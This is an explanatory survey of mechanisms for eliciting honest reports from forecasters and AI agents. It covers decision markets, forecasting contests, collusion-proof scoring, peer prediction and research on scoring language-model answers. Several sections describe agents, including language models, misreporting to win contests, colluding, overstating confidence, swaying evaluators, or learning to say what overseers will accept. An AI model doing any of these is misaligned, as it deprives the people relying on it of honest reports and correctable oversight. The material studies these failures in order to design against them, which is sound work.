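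A reader of the post asked whether bets should count only when the decision is random. That would remove the misleading connection but make manipulation cheaper. If 5% of decisions were random, a trader could influence the other 95% without risking money on them. Honest traders would also earn less from correcting the price. Scaling up the payments, as Chen and colleagues do, would restore both the risk to manipulators and the reward for honest traders, but with 5% of decisions random, the payments would have to be 20 times as large.

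#### Can the market create the problem itself?

Hanson argues that the problem should disappear if the market makes the decision directly and traders have all the relevant information. Other critics reply that a market can create a misleading connection even without an outside decision maker, because the market's approval of a plan reveals what other traders know.

Suppose a company is equally likely to be worth $120 million or $80 million, depending on business conditions that no trader fully understands. It is considering a lavish headquarters that would reduce its value by $5 million either way. Traders believe the market usually approves such luxuries when business is good, so they estimate an 80% chance of good conditions if the market approves the plan and a 20% chance if the market rejects it.

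| Market's decision | Expected value of the company | Value if the decision revealed nothing about business |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | $107 million | $95 million |
| Reject | $88 million | $100 million |

Prices are $19 million higher for approving the headquarters than for rejecting it, although every trader knows that it would waste $5 million. A trader who ignored the signal and sold the approval contract for $95 million would lose $12 million on average. The same effect can make a useful emergency loan look worse than it is, because approving it may suggest that the company is in trouble.

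This effect occurs only if some uncertainty remains when the market decides. If traders could already tell from prices whether business was good, they would learn nothing from approval, and building the headquarters would look $5 million worse than rejecting it. The same would be true if traders were certain that the market would approve it. The critics' argument is therefore strongest when knowledge is scattered among many traders, which is also when an organisation has most to gain from a market. The argument shows that the bias can occur, but not how large it would be in a real organisation.

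### Who decides what reaches the market?

A market open to anyone's proposals has a further weakness, because proposers can profit from their own proposals. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) considers DAOs that approve a proposal if traders expect it to raise the price of the DAO's token. A proposer who would receive money from the DAO may be willing to lose some of it by buying tokens at inflated prices to get the proposal approved. If the proposal fails, those purchases are void, so the attempt costs little.

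Other traders could profit by betting against a bad proposal, but only if they understand it and can afford the risk. A proposer can discourage them by leaving out important details. It can also time the proposal for when a crucial fact is still unsettled, which recreates the problem of the trick coin. A proposer with enough power over the DAO could threaten to harm it if the proposal fails. Traders might then correctly estimate that giving in is better than refusing, although a policy of always refusing would have discouraged the threat.

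One objection is that if a proposal that took money from the DAO passed, traders would expect more like it and value the token at far less, which should help defeat the proposal. The reply is that passing one bad proposal may reveal little about later ones, and that many holders would rather keep their tokens than sell them at a slightly low price.

The proposed defences include random decisions, enforceable promises and markets that let people who own no tokens bet against a proposal. They also require reviewers to reject vague or threatening proposals before trading starts. Those reviewers could approve their own proposals and block their rivals', so members would again have to trust a small group.

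## What happens when reporters compete for a prize or for weight in the average?

A Brier payment keeps a reporter honest if it wants the highest score. Many organisations instead reward reporters for scoring better than others. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give several examples in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, named its top 2% "superforecasters" and paid for their travel to a conference. Netflix offered $1 million for the algorithm that best predicted users' film ratings. A forecaster in such a contest wants to finish first, and the report most likely to win may differ from the forecaster's belief.

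### Contests with one winner

Suppose two agents both believe that a repair has a 0.6 chance of working. The company rewards the one with the better Brier score and tosses a coin if they tie. If both report 0.6, each wins half the time. If one reports 0.61 instead, it wins whenever the repair works, which is 60% of the time, and its expected score worsens by only 0.0001. The other agent can respond with 0.62, and this continues until both report 1. Neither can then gain by changing, because a lower report would win only when the repair fails, which is 40% of the time.

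More rivals make honesty less attractive. If five agents all report 0.6, each wins 20% of the time. If one moves to 0.61, it wins 60% of the time. Moving to 0.59 would also double its chance, to 40%, even though it thinks the repair will probably work.

In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) analyzed this competition when all the forecasters share one belief. If there are enough forecasters, they report only 0 or 1 in equilibrium, and the fraction who report 1 approaches the shared belief as the number of forecasters grows. In the repair example, three agents report 1 and two report 0, so each still wins 20% of the time. An agent that switched to the other report would share its wins with more rivals, and one that reported anything in between would never be closest to the outcome.

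The mean of those five reports is 0.6, exactly what the agents believe, but the median is 1. A median limits the effect of one exaggerator, but it fails here because everyone exaggerates. Witkowski and colleagues also cite a model in which the simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than the simple average of honest ones. They add that better combining rules can take advantage of honest reports. An operator learns almost nothing about what an individual agent believes from a report of 0 or 1.

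Andrew Landgraf thought this way when he won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He told Kaggle that he modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

#### Do more questions restore honesty?

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the best forecaster in a contest can gain by reporting less extreme probabilities than it believes, even when the contest has many questions. Forecasters have often assumed that honest reporting is the best strategy when there are enough questions, because luck then matters less.

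In their example, one forecaster knows that each event has, say, a 90% chance of going a particular way, while the rivals know nothing and report 0.5 every time. The rivals' Brier penalty is always 0.25 per event. A forecaster who honestly reports 0.9 has a penalty of 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, and loses the contest if more than 30% of the events go the unlikely way. Reporting 0.7 raises that limit to 40%, which makes the forecaster more likely to win even though the report is less accurate on average.

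The gain from misreporting can be tiny. With 32 events, the honest forecaster already wins about 99.9% of the time. But the contest doesn't reward accuracy beyond what is needed to win, so even a tiny gain is enough to move the report by 0.2. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants stay roughly honest if each thinks it could win and is unsure enough about the other's reports and the outcomes.

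### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can strictly reward honesty in every case unless it uses chance. Without chance, a contest has finitely many results but infinitely many possible reports, so some false reports must do as well as the truth.

Their remedy is a lottery in which accuracy buys better odds. With *n* forecasters and scores between 0 and 1,

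chance of winning = 1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average of the others' scores)

The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to 1. A forecaster cannot affect the others' scores, so it maximises its chance of winning by maximising its expected score. If the two agents who believe 0.6 enter this lottery, reporting 0.61 instead of 0.6 lowers an agent's chance from 50% to 49.995%, and reporting 1 lowers it to 42%.

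The drawback is that chance plays a large part in choosing the winner. If the best of five agents has an average score of 0.85 and the others average 0.80, the best agent wins only 21% of the time. Even a perfect forecaster facing four hopeless ones would win only 40% of the time.

For contests with many questions, the researchers propose running a separate lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning then approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Honesty remains the best strategy if forecasters think they can learn nothing about one question from the others.

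This design still needs far more questions than a standard contest among honest forecasters. With *n* forecasters, the number grows in proportion to *n* log *n* instead of log *n*, so going from 10 forecasters to 1,000 multiplies it by 300 instead of 3. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) achieves log *n* growth with a less noisy lottery, but guarantees only that forecasters' reports will be close to their beliefs.

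### Scoring forecasters against their best peers

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful competition that has used either kind of lottery. They say this is partly because organisers don't want chance to decide the winner. They attribute the incentive to misreport to noisy outcomes. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who sensibly reported 6% gets a terrible score, and a reckless rival may win.

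WOMAC, short for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd", replaces the outcome with an estimate of the true probability. To score an agent's forecast on one question, it follows these steps:

1. Set aside that agent's reports and that question.
2. Use the outcomes of the other questions to work out which peers to trust. The researchers' preferred version picks the most accurate few per cent.
3. Average those peers' reports on the question that was set aside.
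4. Charge the agent the squared difference between its report and this average.

The agent with the lowest total wins. Unlike peer prediction, which does without outcomes altogether, WOMAC needs them to decide which peers count.

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium in an ideal contest whose organiser knows the true probabilities, but not that WOMAC makes forecasters honest. The proof requires independent and similar questions, and forecasters whose errors are independent and scattered symmetrically around the truth. Each forecaster must also consider a true value more likely the closer it is to the forecaster's own estimate. Under these conditions, a forecaster does best by reporting that estimate if the others are honest too.

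The ideal contest and WOMAC differ most when one agent knows more than its peers. Suppose an agent has found the fault in its logs and believes a repair has a 0.95 chance of working, but its best peers average 0.6. WOMAC would give an honest report a penalty of 0.35², or about 0.12, and a report of 0.6 no penalty. The researchers think contestants are unlikely to try to guess their peers' reports, because the best peers are chosen for how well they predicted real outcomes.

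In data from two past competitions, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions, WOMAC scores predicted forecasters' later accuracy better than ordinary Brier scores did. Everyone was scored on 5 to 40 of the questions, and accuracy was measured on ten others. Because the forecasters had entered ordinary contests, the test measured how well WOMAC identifies skill, not how people would report under it.

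### Giving more weight to a better record

A coordinator that consults the same agents every day can give more weight to those that have been accurate. The usual method, multiplicative weights, works like Hao and Duan's scheme for labellers. It multiplies each agent's weight by 1 − *η* × the agent's Brier penalty, so a larger *η* changes the weights faster. The coordinator then divides every weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

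The division gives agents a reason to misreport. An agent's influence on the average depends on its share, and a good score raises that share more when the other agents have scored badly. The agent therefore gains by shifting its report towards the outcome that would give the others bad scores. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, illustrate this with an agent that believes the probability is 0.5 while all the others report 0.

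Their solution, the Weighted-Score Update, compares each agent with the average before changing its share:

new share = old share × [1 − *η* × (own penalty − average penalty)]

The average weights each agent's penalty by its current share. The new shares add up to 1, so the coordinator doesn't have to divide them by their total. An agent's expected share now falls in direct proportion to its expected penalty, which is lowest when the agent reports honestly.

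Suppose five agents have equal shares of 20% and *η* is 0.5. Four agents report 0, and the fifth believes the probability is 0.5. If the fifth reports 0.5 and the event happens, its penalty is 0.25 and each of the others gets a penalty of 1, so the average is 0.85. The fifth agent's new share is 0.2 × [1 − 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.85)] = 0.26, and each of the others falls to 0.185. The table compares the honest report with a report of 0.6 under both methods.

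| Method and report | Fifth agent's share if the event happens | If it doesn't | Average, at a belief of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, 0.5 (honest) | 30.43% | 17.95% | 24.19% |
| Multiplicative weights, 0.6 | 31.51% | 17.01% | 24.26% |
| Weighted-Score Update, 0.5 (honest) | 26.00% | 18.00% | 22.00% |
| Weighted-Score Update, 0.6 | 26.72% | 17.12% | 21.92% |

The incentive to lie under multiplicative weights is small here, and it shrinks if weights change more slowly. The fifth agent's best report is about 0.58 when *η* is 0.5 and about 0.52 when *η* is 0.1.

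When the coordinator sees every report, keeping agents honest adds little to its total penalty. Over *T* rounds with *K* agents, the new method's total penalty exceeds that of the best single agent by at most 2√(*T* ln *K*), which grows at the same rate as the standard guarantee. With five agents and 10,000 rounds, the excess averages at most about 0.025 per round.

Freeman and colleagues also tested the method on forecasts from 302 people who had each predicted all 267 American football games in the data. It performed almost identically to multiplicative weights, but Hedge, another standard method, did better than both. All the methods received the same reports, so the comparison does not measure any harm from misreporting.

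The guarantee of honesty assumes that agents care only about their share in the next round. An agent that plans further ahead can sometimes gain by lying, though the gains were negligible in the researchers' examples. They built an alternative for far-sighted agents using Witkowski and colleagues' lotteries. It predicted less accurately on the football data, and they could not prove that it would eventually match the best agent.

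The method needs changing if the coordinator can consult only one agent per round. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) studies a version of the Weighted-Score Update for this case. According to *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024), that version's excess penalty can grow as fast as *T*^(2/3) however the coordinator tunes it, whereas standard methods that ignore incentives manage about √*T*. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000 over a million rounds. The gap is specific to this version, because *Incentive-compatible Bandits* also presents honest methods whose excess grows only at the √*T* rate.

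### Letting language models bet on their own forecasts

A record summarises past performance, but a model may know that it is unusually well placed to answer today's question. In July 2026, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, proposed letting each model choose its own weight by placing a bet. Under their design, WALLA, a model submits a forecast and a wager *w*, and the coordinator averages the forecasts using the wagers as weights. Once it knows the outcome, it pays each model

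*w* × (own score − rivals' score − *c* × *w*)

where *c* sets the cost of large wagers. The model can't change its rivals' score, so its best forecast is its belief, whatever it wagers. Its best wager is its expected lead over the rivals divided by 2*c*, or zero if it expects to trail.

With *c* = 0.25, a model that expects to beat its rivals by 0.1 should wager 0.2, for an expected payment of 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 0.01. If it doubles the wager to get more influence, its expected payment falls to zero. Overstating confidence carries no such penalty, which is why Zhou and colleagues' agents could do it so easily. The coordinator may have to subsidise the payments, but with scores between 0 and 1 its loss on each question can't exceed 1/(4*c*), however many models take part.

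Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. They left the models unchanged and trained a small network for each to choose wagers based on the model's internal activity and past payments. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows results for a central system that can read every model's internal activity, a level of access that independent companies would be unlikely to allow.

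| Test | Equal weights | WALLA | Central system |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (medical research): four copies of one model, one given the relevant abstract | 71.7 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| PubMedQA: four different models, one given the relevant abstract | 76.5 | 82.1 | 84.8 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams): four different models | 76.5 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge): four different models | 85.2 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
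| ARC-Challenge (school science): four different models | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 |

WALLA helped most when one model had information that the others lacked. With eight copies instead of four, equal weighting fell to 67.2% while WALLA stayed at 87.1%. The strongest model alone scored 87.2% on MMLU and 90.4% on ARC-Challenge, slightly better than WALLA on both.

A forecasting test showed why confidence makes a poor weight. The researchers built questions on which extra evidence often moved the correct forecast closer to even odds, so the best-informed model sounded the least sure. With four copies, equal weighting missed the correct probabilities by an average of 33 percentage points. Weighting by confidence missed by 44 and WALLA by 9. (The measure is total variation distance, the largest gap between two forecasts for any set of outcomes.)

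The models in these tests learned to wager but could not misreport, because their unchanged output was used as their forecasts. The case for honest forecasts therefore rests on the theorem, which assumes that each model acts only to increase its payment. A model with a stake in the decision could accept a loss on a large wager to move the average.

Under one version of WALLA, a model with no knowledge of its own can also make a safe profit. Suppose two rivals with equal wagers forecast 0.4 and 0.8. Their Brier penalties average 0.20 if the event happens and 0.40 if it doesn't. A third model that reports 0.6 has a penalty of 0.16 or 0.36, so it beats their average by 0.04 either way and can profit from a small wager. A second version prevents this by comparing the third model with the rivals' average forecast instead of their average score.

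### A sure profit from collusion

Groups of forecasters can exploit the same arithmetic. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the example of three experts who believe the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%. A client pays each one separately, using a Brier score. If they report honestly, they earn a total of 2.38 if it rains and 1.78 if it doesn't. If all three report 60%, the average of their beliefs, they earn 2.52 or 1.92. They gain 0.14 either way and can divide it so that each expert is better off. A company that runs all three as AI agents doesn't need to divide the gain, because it collects the total.

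The gain equals the sum of the squared distances between the experts' beliefs and the average, here 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3². The gain from collusion is therefore largest when the experts disagree most, which is also when the client most needs to know that they disagree. A client who uses the plain mean still gets 60%, but can no longer give the better experts more weight or learn from the outcome which of them was right.

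Chun and Shachter proved in 2011 that under every strictly proper scoring rule, experts who disagree can gain jointly by coordinating their reports if the client scores them separately. Two experts cannot gain jointly if each receives its own score minus the other's, as in Hudson's zero-sum scheme for conditional forecasts. With three experts, the same approach stops all three from gaining together, but any two can still gain half as much as they would under separate scores.

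An earlier partial solution worked only if the client banned reports close to 0 or 1, and it could require enormous payments. Neyman and Roughgarden found the first rule that rewards honesty and rules out a sure joint gain for groups of any size. If nobody reports exactly 0 or 1, a simple version for *m* experts is

payment = own score − (*m* − 1)² × score of the others' average report

plus any fixed amount needed to keep payments positive. Each expert still does best alone by being honest, because its report affects only the first term. The second term makes a group's total depend only on its average report, so the experts gain nothing by replacing their different beliefs with that average. If they move the average, they lose in at least one kind of weather.

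| Payment rule and reports | Total if it rains | Total if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Brier scores, honest | 2.38 | 1.78 |
| Separate Brier scores, all report 60% | 2.52 | 1.92 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's rule, honest | −7.56 | −5.76 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's rule, all report 60% | −7.56 | −5.76 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's rule, all report 1% | −0.18 | −9.00 |

The last row shows that experts can still expect to gain by misreporting together. If they all report 1%, as a group they gain 7.38 if it rains and lose 3.24 if it doesn't. Even the expert who thinks rain has only a 40% chance expects the group to gain about 1. The gain is no longer certain, but experts willing to take the risk would send the client a forecast far from anything they believe. Neyman and Roughgarden recognised that their rule allowed such expected gains and asked whether any rule that rewards honesty could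 prevent them. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) presented payment rules that do. They keep honesty strictly best for each expert and leave no group a joint misreport that all its members expect to profit from.

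## How can reports be scored when the truth is never observed?

The payments in the previous section depend on learning how at least some events turned out. Sometimes a company never learns the outcome, such as when it asks agents whether a repair silently damaged old records that nobody will ever check. It can still compare the agents' reports with one another.

### Paying for agreement

Suppose two agents inspect a repair separately and each reports "sound" or "unsound". The company pays each agent 1 if the reports match and nothing if they differ. Half of all repairs are sound. An agent finds nothing wrong with 85% of sound repairs and 45% of unsound ones. The figures come from a product-review example in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), which introduced the peer prediction method.

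Honest agents' reports match 62.5% of the time, so each agent earns 0.625 on average. If both always report "sound", each earns 1 every time without inspecting anything.

An agent would lie even without such an agreement. When it finds a problem, there is still a 54% chance that the other agent found none, because faults are easy to miss. If it expects the other agent to be honest, it earns 0.54 on average by saying "sound" and 0.46 by reporting the problem.

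### Treating a report as a forecast

In peer prediction, the company uses each agent's report to forecast the other agent's report, then pays the first agent according to the forecast's accuracy. With these figures, the forecast chance that the other agent will say "sound" is 71% if the first agent reports "sound" and 54% if it reports "unsound". The company does the calculation, so the agents only have to report what they found.

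Suppose the company uses the Brier payment, with the other agent's report in place of the outcome. If the other agent is honest, the expected payments are:

| What the agent finds | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 0.795 | 0.764 |
| A problem | 0.751 | 0.720 |

An agent that finds a problem can now report it even if it doesn't expect the other agent to have found one too. It only needs to believe that the other agent is less likely than usual to report "sound".

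Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but so is everyone always giving the same report, because no agent can gain by being the only one to change. Each agent earns 0.917 if everyone always says "sound" and 0.713 if everyone always says "unsound", compared with an average of 0.780 when everyone is honest.

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) proved in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that schemes like this one, with two possible findings, have between seven and nine equilibria. The repair example has seven: one in which agents report honestly, two in which they all give the same answer whatever they find, and four in which they choose some of their answers at random. In one of these last four, agents that find a problem still say "sound" 19% of the time, and each earns 0.797, slightly more than when all agents are honest.

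Kong and colleagues make honesty the best-paid equilibrium in two steps. They first adjust the payments so that honesty pays more than the equilibria in which agents answer randomly. In one of their designs, the company pays nothing when two reports differ, 1 when both agents give the rarer answer, and less when both give the common one. In the repair example, a payment of 0.6 for agreeing on "sound" is low enough to keep honesty an equilibrium, because an agent that finds a problem expects 0.46 from reporting it and 0.32 from hiding it. But agents who always say "unsound" would then earn 1.

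They deal with constant answers by fining an agent whenever all the others give the same report. An agent's own report cannot affect its fine, so the fine doesn't change which report is best for it. With 31 honest agents in the repair example, the other 30 would all agree only about 0.4% of the time. With a fine of 0.3, each honest agent would therefore lose about 0.001 on average, but if all the agents always said "sound", each would lose the full 0.3. The method needs a fairly large group. Thirty agents were enough in one of their less favourable examples, but no such scheme works with two.

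People may not settle on honest reporting even when it is an equilibrium. Kong and colleagues describe an experiment by Gao and colleagues on Amazon Mechanical Turk, in which participants told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. The task took little effort, so participants had no reason to lie for the flat fee. Nobody had told them that honesty was an equilibrium under peer prediction.

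### Making constant answers worthless

Another approach pays an agent for how much its report helps to predict someone else's:

payment = log P(other's report, given this report) − log P(other's report)

On average, this payment equals the mutual information between the two reports, which measures how much one reveals about the other. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) explains that an agent that distorts its report can only lower this quantity. If everyone always says "sound", the reports reveal nothing about one another, and everyone earns zero.

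*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) reaches a similar result for markets that use later forecasts in place of the truth. Traders can still all give the same uninformative forecast, but they earn nothing by doing so.

Agents who always give the same answer earn zero only if whoever calculates the probabilities knows they do this. In the repair example, honest agents earn about 0.015 on average, using natural logarithms. If they switched to always saying "sound" while the company still assumed they were honest, each would earn log(0.71/0.65), or about 0.09, six times as much.

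### Peer prediction for language models

Calculating these probabilities is harder when the reports are long written answers. In January 2026, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) gave that job to a language model in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Their method scores one model's answer as follows:

1. Show another model, called the expert, three earlier questions with the answers of two participants, Alice and Bob.
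2. Show the expert a new question and Alice's answer to it.
3. Measure how probable the expert considers Bob's actual answer.
4. Repeat the measurement without Alice's answers.
5. Give Alice the increase in the log probability of Bob's answer.

Each participant takes both roles with every other participant, and its scores are added up. In the theory, the experts also earn payments for accurate predictions, but the researchers left these payments out of their experiments.

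In slides on the study, Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question from the 1982 SAT. A circle rolls once around another circle with three times its radius, and students must say how many times it rotates. The obvious answer is 3, which the exam's writers gave, but the correct answer is 4. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say 3, but someone who believes the answer is 3 is unlikely to predict that others will say 4. A well-informed answer can therefore help an expert predict a less informed one, even if the expert cannot solve the problem.

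#### Weak experts and strong participants

Qiu and colleagues tested experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The participants were copies of a larger or smaller model, some told to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. For comparison, the researchers had the same experts judge each answer on a scale from 1 to 10.

The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, and it still separated honest from deceptive answers when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. The researchers suggest that this is because a weak expert relies more on a participant's answer than an expert that can solve the problem alone. A misleading answer would therefore harm the weak expert's predictions more and earn a lower score.

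The trend was uneven. With Qwen2.5-7B as the participant, a 0.36-billion-parameter expert scored the honest copy higher than the deceptive one on 78.5% of questions. A 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44%, worse than chance.

Another test measured how well the scores predicted whether an answer was correct. The participating models had 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The table shows correlations, which tend to be low when one of the two variables has only two possible values, here right and wrong.

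| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

A developer with a trustworthy 7-billion-parameter model should therefore use it as a judge for models of this size. Peer prediction is more useful when every available judge is much weaker than the models it must assess.

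Peer prediction also worked better in science and mathematics than in other subjects, and better on reasoning tasks than on knowledge tasks. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy across topics was about 0.8 in mathematics and in biology, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge.

#### Training on peer scores

To test the method in training, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge recovered less.

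The paired answers came from four copies of Llama, only one of which was instructed to deceive, and this honest majority may have affected the results. In a separate test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

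#### What the theorems assume

Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. The proof assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related, and that the experts know the participants' strategy. The three earlier questions in each prompt give an expert some evidence of that strategy, but a group that suddenly changed its strategy could mislead the expert.

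A second theorem doesn't assume that participants and experts start with the same beliefs. Honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if they come from the same population, their disagreements have a limit, and there are enough of them. For example, suppose the two limits on variation in the theorem add up to 2, and the designer wants 95% confidence that no participant can gain more than 0.1 by lying. For questions with four possible answers, the formula gives about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. Free-form answers would require far more. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its success doesn't follow from the theorem and is instead evidence about those models.

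Both theorems cover only one participant changing its strategy at a time. According to the slides, a participant also earns nothing for revealing information that no other participant has, because that information does not help predict the others' answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest using large and varied groups to discourage collusion and to make participants unsure whether others share their information, but they describe these remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions". WOMAC has a similar difficulty with an unusually well-informed agent.

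### Separating the decision from the payment

A company could instead ask a language model to judge an agent's work, but the model might read the agent's own account of the work and believe it. *Beyond Self-Resolution*, published by Nicolas Della Penna in July 2026, proposes that an agent's report may influence the decision but must not influence the label used to pay that agent. The label is whatever the payment compares the report with, such as a test result, an audit or other agents' reports.

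Suppose several agents bid to move a company's main computer system to a new provider. A single language model could read the bids, choose the winner, judge the finished work and set the payment. But the winner's confident prose might influence how the model judges the work. Della Penna would let the company use every bid to choose the winner, but judge the work by evidence such as hidden tests, system logs and later audits. Using a second language model to judge the work does not solve this problem if that model still reads the winner's summary.

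#### Leakage

Leakage measures how far the actual label departs from one the agent cannot influence. That label would come from a hypothetical reference evaluator that knows the decision and has all the other permitted evidence but never sees the agent's report. For a yes-or-no label, the leakage *ε* is the largest gap between the two evaluators' probabilities of answering yes, over all possible reports and decisions.

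Honesty is sure to be an agent's best strategy, if the others are honest, when

*m* > *D* + 2*Lε*

Here *m* is the margin for honesty, the least an agent would lose in expected payment by lying to the reference evaluator. *D* is the most the agent could gain from the decision by lying. *L* is the label sensitivity, how much the payment can change when the label changes.

With *m* = 0.3, *D* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.25 when leakage is 0.1, so the guarantee of honesty holds. When leakage is 0.15, the right-hand side is 0.35 and the guarantee fails. The limit on leakage is 0.125.

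Suppose an agent finds a problem with a repair, and the reference evaluator has a 65% chance of calling the repair unsound. The company gives the agent a reward of 1 if its report matches the evaluator's label. The agent also gains 0.05 if it says "sound" and the company accepts the repair. In the worst case, leakage makes the evaluator less likely to agree with an honest report and more likely to agree with a false one.

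| Leakage | Expected gain from honesty | Expected gain from lying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 |
| 0.125 | 0.525 | 0.475 + 0.05 = 0.525 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 |

This can happen even if the agent has no influence on the evaluator. An evaluator that always leans towards "sound" by 15 percentage points produces the last row, and the agent can score higher by reporting what the evaluator already tends to believe. If the evaluator were accurate after an honest report and only a false report could sway it, then with leakage of 0.15 an honest report would still score higher than a false one, 0.65 to 0.55.

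#### Why paying more does not help

Multiplying the payment by *c* changes the condition to

*c*(*m* − 2*Lε*) > *D*

A larger payment makes the agent's stake in the decision matter less by comparison, but it multiplies the rewards for honesty and for misleading the evaluator by the same factor. In the example, a leakage of 0.14 leaves a difference of 0.02 inside the brackets, so the company can restore honesty by paying more than 2.5 times as much. At 0.15 the difference is zero, and no payment is large enough. Above 0.15 the difference is negative, so in the worst case a larger payment makes lying more profitable.

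The company can reduce leakage by checking a random share of cases with the reference evaluator. If leakage is 0.15, checking just over one case in six brings its effective level below 0.125. The agent's report must not affect which cases the company checks.

The company can estimate how easily a report can sway the evaluator by swapping in a different report, keeping the decision and other evidence the same, and checking whether the label changes. This test won't reveal a bias that affects every report equally. It also cannot prove that leakage is low when there are many possible labels, so Della Penna recommends limiting what the evaluator can learn from the report.

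#### Using other agents' reports as the label

A label used to score an agent's report has no leakage if it uses only other agents' reports and those agents cannot see the report being scored. *Beyond Self-Resolution* compares scoring with such a label to paying everyone according to a shared conclusion. Its example has two yes-or-no questions, with yes and no equally likely, and each agent has a clue about one of them. The coordinator takes a majority vote on each question, and the shared conclusion depends on both results.

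Suppose each clue is right 70% of the time and payments range from 0 to 1. Under the shared scheme, a lie costs an agent at most 0.26 with five agents per question and at most 0.03 with 21, because one report matters only when the others are evenly split, which is rarer in larger groups. If the company instead pays each agent for matching the majority of the others on its question, a lie costs 0.23 with five agents and 0.37 with 21.

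But this still rewards agents for agreeing. It rewards honesty here because yes and no are equally likely, so an agent's own clue is the best guide to what the others will say. Agents who all agree to say yes still get the highest reward. Removing leakage stops an agent from influencing its own label, but agents can still coordinate to influence each other's labels.

### The impossibility of eliciting latent knowledge

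Payments influence an agent that wants to be paid, but a developer who trains a model usually hopes it will stay honest even in conversations where nobody scores its answers. "Eliciting latent knowledge" is the problem of training a capable model to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe.

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on a model's answers cannot guarantee that the model will report what it believes, even if the feedback is always correct during training. Suppose a company trains a model to assess repairs and rewards it when its answer matches its inspectors' judgment, which is always correct during training. A model that reports what it believes would earn full reward, but so would an "evaluation simulator" that reports what the inspectors will conclude.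 If the company later asks about a repair with a fault too subtle for the inspectors to detect, the honest model reports the fault, while the evaluation simulator says the repair is sound.

The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The reward matches the evaluator's best guess about the truth, and that guess is always right during training.
- The evaluator makes mistakes in at least one situation that training did not cover.
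- The training method has no preference between models that perform equally well in training.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator, but the theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. If honesty were easier to learn than predicting the evaluator, training might favour honesty, and the third assumption would fail. It could also fail if developers found a way to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity and reward honesty directly. On the other hand, the theorem assumes that the model and its developers describe the world in the same terms, which may make the problem look easier than it is.

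A second, stronger theorem applies if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict. In that case, every model that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. The theorem assumes that the model's answer affects only its reward, so it does not directly cover a coordinator that acts on the answer.

#### Do several reporters escape?

Friedl and colleagues model only one agent, but their evaluator can be any mechanism, including one that compares an agent's answers with those of others. Their proof also rests on a general lemma that covers any reward two different goals would satisfy equally well during training. Adding reporters therefore isn't enough to avoid the problem they identify. A model could learn to say whatever earns a high peer score, and it would look honest as long as honest answers scored best.

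In Qiu and colleagues' tests with the 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored best when one of the four participants was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored best when two or three were. A model trained with one deceptive participant could therefore be honest or merely seek high scores, and only its answers with two or three deceptive participants would show which.

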